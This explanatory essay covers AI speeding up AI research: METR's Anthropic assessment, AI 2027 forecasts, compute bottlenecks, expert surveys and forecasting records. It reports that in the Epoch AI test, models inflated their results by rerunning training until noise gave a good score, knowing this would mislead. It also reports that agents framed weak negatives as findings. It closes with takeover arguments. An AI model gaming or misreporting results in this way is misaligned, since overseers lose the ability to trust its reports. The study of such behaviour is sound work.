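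METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers thought it might soon be able to.

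Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The evidence might not settle the matter anyway, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

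METR also has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR does not seem to have sought this result. Mowshowitz notes that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

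Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a private version, which METR was allowed to read, the company put its central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

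The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". A company crosses it when progress is twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

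### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might take over AI research. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted to work out what an AI takeover would look like, because many people talked about one without doing so.

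The scenario's dates came from two early forecasting models, one for when AI would automate coding and one for how fast AI would progress afterwards. In December 2025 the group replaced them with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback loop in three stages.

1. AI takes over coding. Researchers can then run more experiments, though they still need computing power for them.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running and to learn from the results. The same number of experiments then produces more progress.
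3. AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if improvements in taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, much as a has to outweigh b in the formula.

Before METR's assessment, the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

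Even 65% may have been generous. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own grading, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. Naam found an even larger gap in the length of tasks AI could do at an 80% success rate. The scenario's figures were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. Revenue was the exception, and by the summer the leading companies were earning more than *AI 2027* had predicted.

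Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts. They took METR's figures to mean that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That put actual progress about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

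Kokotajlo previously saw an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so.

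The 2027 forecast came from several calculations. The simplest extends the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Davidson's toy model of a software-only intelligence explosion gives superintelligence in about a year, so the superhuman researcher would come earlier.

The forecasters also ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

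The February date deserves little weight. The model behind it gave less than a 4% chance to what then happened, so its structure may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that fit does not fix that. The group looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Extending the recent trend in a straight line avoids this problem, but it depends on METR having measured that trend correctly. If the true acceleration were 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2x. Greenblatt had expected that much before the assessment, and it would have given no one a reason to change their forecast.

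### Whether computing power holds research back

To double a company's overall progress, AI has to make its researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra's post explains why in three steps.

Progress in AI comes partly from better software and partly from using more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for some uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

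Software progress also requires experiments, which need chips. In the simple model Cotra uses, researchers and experiments matter equally, and progress is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double software progress, and nine times as fast to triple it.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

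That is an extraordinary figure. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold speed-up of this kind would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful at the time.

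Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12x in informal Slack polls, which they answered by choosing emoji. This fits Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Counting output is also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, with the caveat that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

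Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its normal trend, makes software progress 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast. Overall progress becomes about 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no extra help. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also want to give them more chips, because they would have more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026) concluded in a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that allowing for this brings AI's share of the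 acceleration below 50%.

This argument rests on incentives, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power its experiments used. One could also argue that AI caused the extra spending on experiments. But for forecasting, it matters a lot whether the acceleration came from cleverer AI or from more chips. A company can move chips from other uses to experiments for a while, but eventually its experiments can grow only as fast as its total supply of chips.

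Whether computing power for experiments keeps pace with research labour can determine whether there is an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.8. If computing power grows in step with labour, a is 1 and d is 0.2, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If computing power stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives an a of 0.55, and d is −0.25. Each doubling then takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion.

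*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which also mean that many experiments need less computing power. This reply is reasonable for ideas that researchers can test on a small model, but weaker for ideas that only work in very large models, because testing those eventually requires training a very large model.

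*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against Tadepalli's view, but Anthropic redacted the details.

Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become so much faster. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than lose the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep using the best current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

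The question is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them weigh AI against something else they value. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answer leaves out whatever researchers had gained from AI by then. Conditions at OpenAI may also differ from those at Anthropic. Even so, these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3x and 12x, and the estimates from Anthropic's staff polls are probably much too high.

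### Tests of AI as a researcher

Another way to test whether AI can do AI research is to give it a research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so getting in was not very difficult. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also explain why peer review is a poor test. NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Someone testing an AI could also submit many papers and report only those that were accepted.

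In a different test, Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, and additional computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They could tell whether it had made progress because they had spent months on the same question.

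The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. At first the agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They dismissed these after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.

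The agents also made poor use of their resources and feedback. Both spent less than half of their budget for AI use and stopped with hours left, although their papers did not meet their own standards. When AI reviewers criticised the work, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, and a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, had nearly all the same problems.

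*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a numerical target. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a problem that people had recently addressed by inventing SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

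On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding what fell outside the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would be misleading. A company that used such a model as a researcher would have to check everything the model wrote, which would use up some of the time saved.

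Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, the models evidently had trouble making it work.

### Whether the findings conflict

METR measured how quickly a whole company was improving its models, with people choosing the questions and AI helping to answer them. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues measured whether AI could carry out a project alone. Both results can be true, because an assistant that writes excellent code but has poor judgment may greatly help a researcher with good judgment. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions unaided.

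The models differed as well. Anthropic's staff use unreleased models and can spend far more than $3,000 on them. AI companies also report successes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol rather vague instructions and had it carry out the final stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. That is real AI research, but of a kind whose success can be measured with test scores.

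The largest estimates of uplift are harder to reconcile with this. Suppose choosing experiments and interpreting results, which require judgment, take a fifth of a researcher's time. If AI did everything else instantly, the researcher would work five times as fast, but no faster until AI helped with judgment too. A fivefold speed-up is within Cotra's range for what would initially double the pace of progress. A tenfold speed-up would require that judgment take no more than a tenth of the researcher's time, or that AI already be good at it.

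The forecasts for 2027 conflict with the tests more directly. A superhuman AI researcher has to replace people entirely, so it needs the judgment that the agents lacked. In a typical run of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's figures, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. The models in the two tests fell far short of that. Anthropic's internal models may have been much better, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far higher than those of a year earlier would have. But the 2027 forecasts can be right only if AI's judgment improves very quickly, and the evidence that it is doing so is mostly redacted or indirect.

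Even full automation of AI research would leave a gap before superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment concerns only AI research, where experiments run on computers and many results are easy to score. To become better than the best surgeons, negotiators or biologists, AI may need data that can't be collected in a data centre. The AI Futures Model treats closing this gap as one more stage of AI research, which automated researchers would complete quickly. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often reject that assumption, and METR's findings at Anthropic give them no reason to accept it.

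## What surveys and forecasters say, and how past forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecasts come from a handful of people who specialize in the subject. Other groups have surveyed thousands of AI researchers or asked people with a good record of predicting elections and wars. The median dates from these groups for something like human-level AI range from 2047 to 2116, while the heads of AI companies expect it by 2029. The dates differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they were answering different questions in different years.

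### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. Its fourth and latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the larger 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Forecasters still quote the dates from that round more than any others.

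AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" as the point when they can do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

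| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance, according to the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the two medians is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that ought not to matter. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference in optimism between the two groups can't explain the gap. It also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year.

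The dates also changed between surveys taken little more than a year apart, a period in which ChatGPT made language models famous. The median date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers evidently work out a date when asked rather than holding a settled one, and both the question's wording and recent news affect their answer.

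The wording has also changed from one survey to another. In their earlier questionnaire, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet that standard even if it did a third of all jobs very badly, so the questionnaire's dates are for a much easier milestone than the dates in later surveys.

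AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly good reply to the common criticism that the people who answer such surveys are the ones already excited or worried about AI. In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. In the invitation, they described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". About one respondent in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, too few to move a median far.

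The organisers found that some groups were less likely to answer, including researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia. Those in this group who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than other respondents did, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

A more basic problem is that being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting it. AI Impacts itself describes the dates as rough estimates, and defends the survey by arguing that governments will act on somebody's guess anyway.

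The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also asked about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, 21% called it about even, and half thought it unlikely. Nine years later, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers accepted that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The two groups aren't comparable, since one was a broad sample and the other a small set of prominent people, but the idea had clearly become respectable.

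### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes AI experts, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Its expertsGave their answers much more care than most opinion polls get. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

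In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is stricter than what most people mean by human-level AI, since the system must beat nine professionals out of ten, but it excludes physical work.

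The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Journalists usually report only these dates, but the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the panel's figures. Combining medians from two questions is only approximate, but it shows that the panel was more cautious than "AGI by 2050" suggests.

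The question also asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed. Experts might argue for years over a system that already met the definition, so AGI itself could arrive somewhat earlier than the forecast date. An older LEAP question caused similar confusion. The summary in *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had asked people to predict what the panellists would say, not how likely rapid progress was.

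The panel expects large changes well before 2050. Its experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it will be bigger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. The second figure implies about a one in three chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, though the same experts' median date for AGI is a decade later.

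### People close to the leading companies

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, contrasts them with industry leaders' predictions that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

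Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report, recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, provided that nobody slows development down. The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has long argued that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

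METR's report on Anthropic prompted many of the autumn's revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation rather than a real possibility.

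### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

In late November, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. They agreed on more than Patel had expected. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

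Their reasons concern what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up without more chips or new outside data. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil says the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. In terms of the earlier formula, he doubts that d stays above zero for long without more chips.

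Kokotajlo bases his forecast on how close companies seem to be to fully automating AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Today's AI has well-known weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, and he expects automated researchers to fix them fairly quickly. Much of the dispute is about whether they would. Automated researchers will soon work out how to learn efficiently from little data if that is simply a hard research problem, but they may be stuck for years if it requires experience that no data centre can supply.

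Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their probabilities for 2029 are closer than those dates suggest. Erdil's is 20%, or odds of one to four, and Kokotajlo's is at least 50%, or even odds. Someone who started at 20% would reach 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't.

Some of that evidence may come by the end of 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true and AI research still depends on people at the end of the year, that would favor his view over Kokotajlo's without refuting either.

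The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

| Milestone | Forecast | By whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | AI researchers, October 2023 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 | AI researchers, October 2023 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 |
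| The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 |
| AI that can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark, May 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz, November 2026 |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Paul Christiano, November 2026 |
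| Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 |
| AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 |
| The same | About 20% before 2029 | Ege Erdil, November 2026 |
| Full automation | Median 2040 | Ege Erdil, November 2026 |

More recent forecasts mostly give earlier dates, partly because their milestones are often narrower. A machine could replace AI researchers and still be unable to nurse a patient. The more recent forecasters had also seen more AI progress. The researchers answered in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and the LEAP panel answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR reported on Anthropic.

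### Predictions that came too soon

AI has a long history of confident predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, thought in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

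Simon, Minsky and Good based their forecasts on early programs rather than a measured trend. The programs could prove theorems and play board games, which are hard for people, so the three men supposed that easier tasks like recognising a cup would soon follow. The easier tasks took much longer. People could easily make the same inference in 2026, when AI can do research mathematics but failed Epoch AI's test of ordinary office work.

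These disappointments made academic AI researchers cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California, where academic researchers were reluctant to speculate about the future. Overpromising had given the field a bad name during the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, and academics had learned to stress rigorous results. The paper also notes that it has since become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not be able to do soon.

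Premature predictions have continued. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

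One correct prediction in five is a poor score, but the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's error was partly one of timing. Hinton's was much worse, because hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the deadline. The site also picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are rarely modest.

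### Predictions that came too late

Recent numerical forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

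One of his examples is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. In August 2025 Todd, a LEAP panellist, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that an earlier group's median prediction for the end of 2025 had already been passed by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 24%.

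Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which critics called wildly aggressive, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

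In LEAP's first report, the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The result is consistent with that forecast, but 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only 4% a year, so the panel didn't expect it this soon. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions about politics and economics, so it is odd that they too keep underestimating AI. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly.

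Todd has a stake in this conclusion. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and in March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Readers accused him of believing company hype, but by his own scoring he was, if anything, too cautious. He does publish his misses, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high, and anyone can check the test scores.

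How he chose the forecasts matters more than his motives. A 2025 forecast that AI will reach a score by 2030 can be shown to be too slow before then if AI reaches the score early, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030. A review in October 2026 will therefore find many forecasts that AI has already beaten and few that it has failed to meet. This can't explain FrontierMath or the Millennium problems, but it means the full record will probably look less one-sided once the deadlines pass.

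### From test scores to superintelligence

Correcting forecasters' AGI dates by the size of past errors gives results that depend almost entirely on which error one chooses. Todd expected AI to need between four and five and a half years to get almost everything right on FrontierMath, and it took 13 months, so his estimate was too long by a factor of four or five. The LEAP experts' AGI date of 2050 was 24 years away when they gave it, and dividing that by four or five moves it to the early 2030s. Dividing by 1.5 instead gives 2042. The same method would push the dates in *AI 2027* later, because Todd estimates that progress has gone at 70% to 90% of the pace in that scenario.

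The errors are also less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the new trend continued, his forecasts were too low on several tests at once. Because these errors share a cause, they are closer to one mistake than to many, and they are weak evidence about whether the trend will hold until 2030.

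Test scores also make forecasting errors look larger than they are, because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and steeply in the middle. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 will be at least 62 points too low, but AI passed 32% only about a year earlier than he expected. A one-year error that is large in an 18-month forecast would be trivial in a forecast for 2050.

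Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated its test scores. Economic effects are more relevant to superintelligence than test scores are, because AI that does nearly all cognitive work would eventually change GDP and employment. A forecaster could reasonably argue that AI is improving faster at tests than at jobs. The counterargument is that an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, with little visible effect on the wider economy at first.

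The most relevant past forecasts are about acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective" computing power would triple by 2029. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace by autumn 2026 makes those odds look low, although the forecast was for a tripling and METR studied only one company.

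Recent forecasting misses are good evidence that people can't reliably judge how fast AI improves from year to year. They weaken any claim that AI certainly won't do something by 2030. They are much weaker evidence for a particular date for superintelligence, because no forecaster has a record of predicting it. The only superintelligence forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such as Good's, were wrong.

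### Selection and incentives

AI researchers and forecasters are self-selected, partly by their views on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field's potential, since others are less likely to enter it. Amateur forecasters can be even more self-selected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. If such a group answers one year's questions well, its views about 2040 become somewhat more credible, but its members didn't form those views independently.

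Forecasters have different incentives. A company that says superintelligence is near can find it easier to raise money and hire researchers. Such claims also bring safety organisations donors and attention. Academics have the reputation of their field to protect, and a public sceptic who has called something impossible has a reason to find fault when it happens. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

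Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. It is hard to tell whether incentives or knowledge explain the difference, because company researchers gain more from optimism but also see models months before anyone else. Their forecast dates deserve extra weight if they reflect knowledge that outsiders lack, but less if they reflect loyalty. METR's visit to Anthropic supports the knowledge explanation, because outsiders who went in not expecting much acceleration came out reporting that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

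An employer's interests are also a poor guide to an individual's views. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and gives one of the later dates in the table. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants the leading companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, a position unlikely to help OpenAI raise money. Forecasts that go against a person's interests are better evidence of sincere belief than forecasts that serve them. Even sincere beliefs can seem inconsistent with behaviour. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes AI researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as they did before.

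## Why a superintelligence might not leave room for humans

People who agree that superintelligence may arrive by 2030 still disagree about whether humans would survive it. The best-known argument for pessimism does not require a machine that hates anyone. It has four premises:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal.
2. Resources and continued operation help with most goals.
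3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.
4. When a much more capable agent wants something, it usually gets its way.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will probably have goals its developers didn't intend, and nobody will be able to stop it.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the first premise as the *orthogonality thesis*. He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease.

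A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom replied with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants. Bostrom likewise argued that even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly without understanding them.

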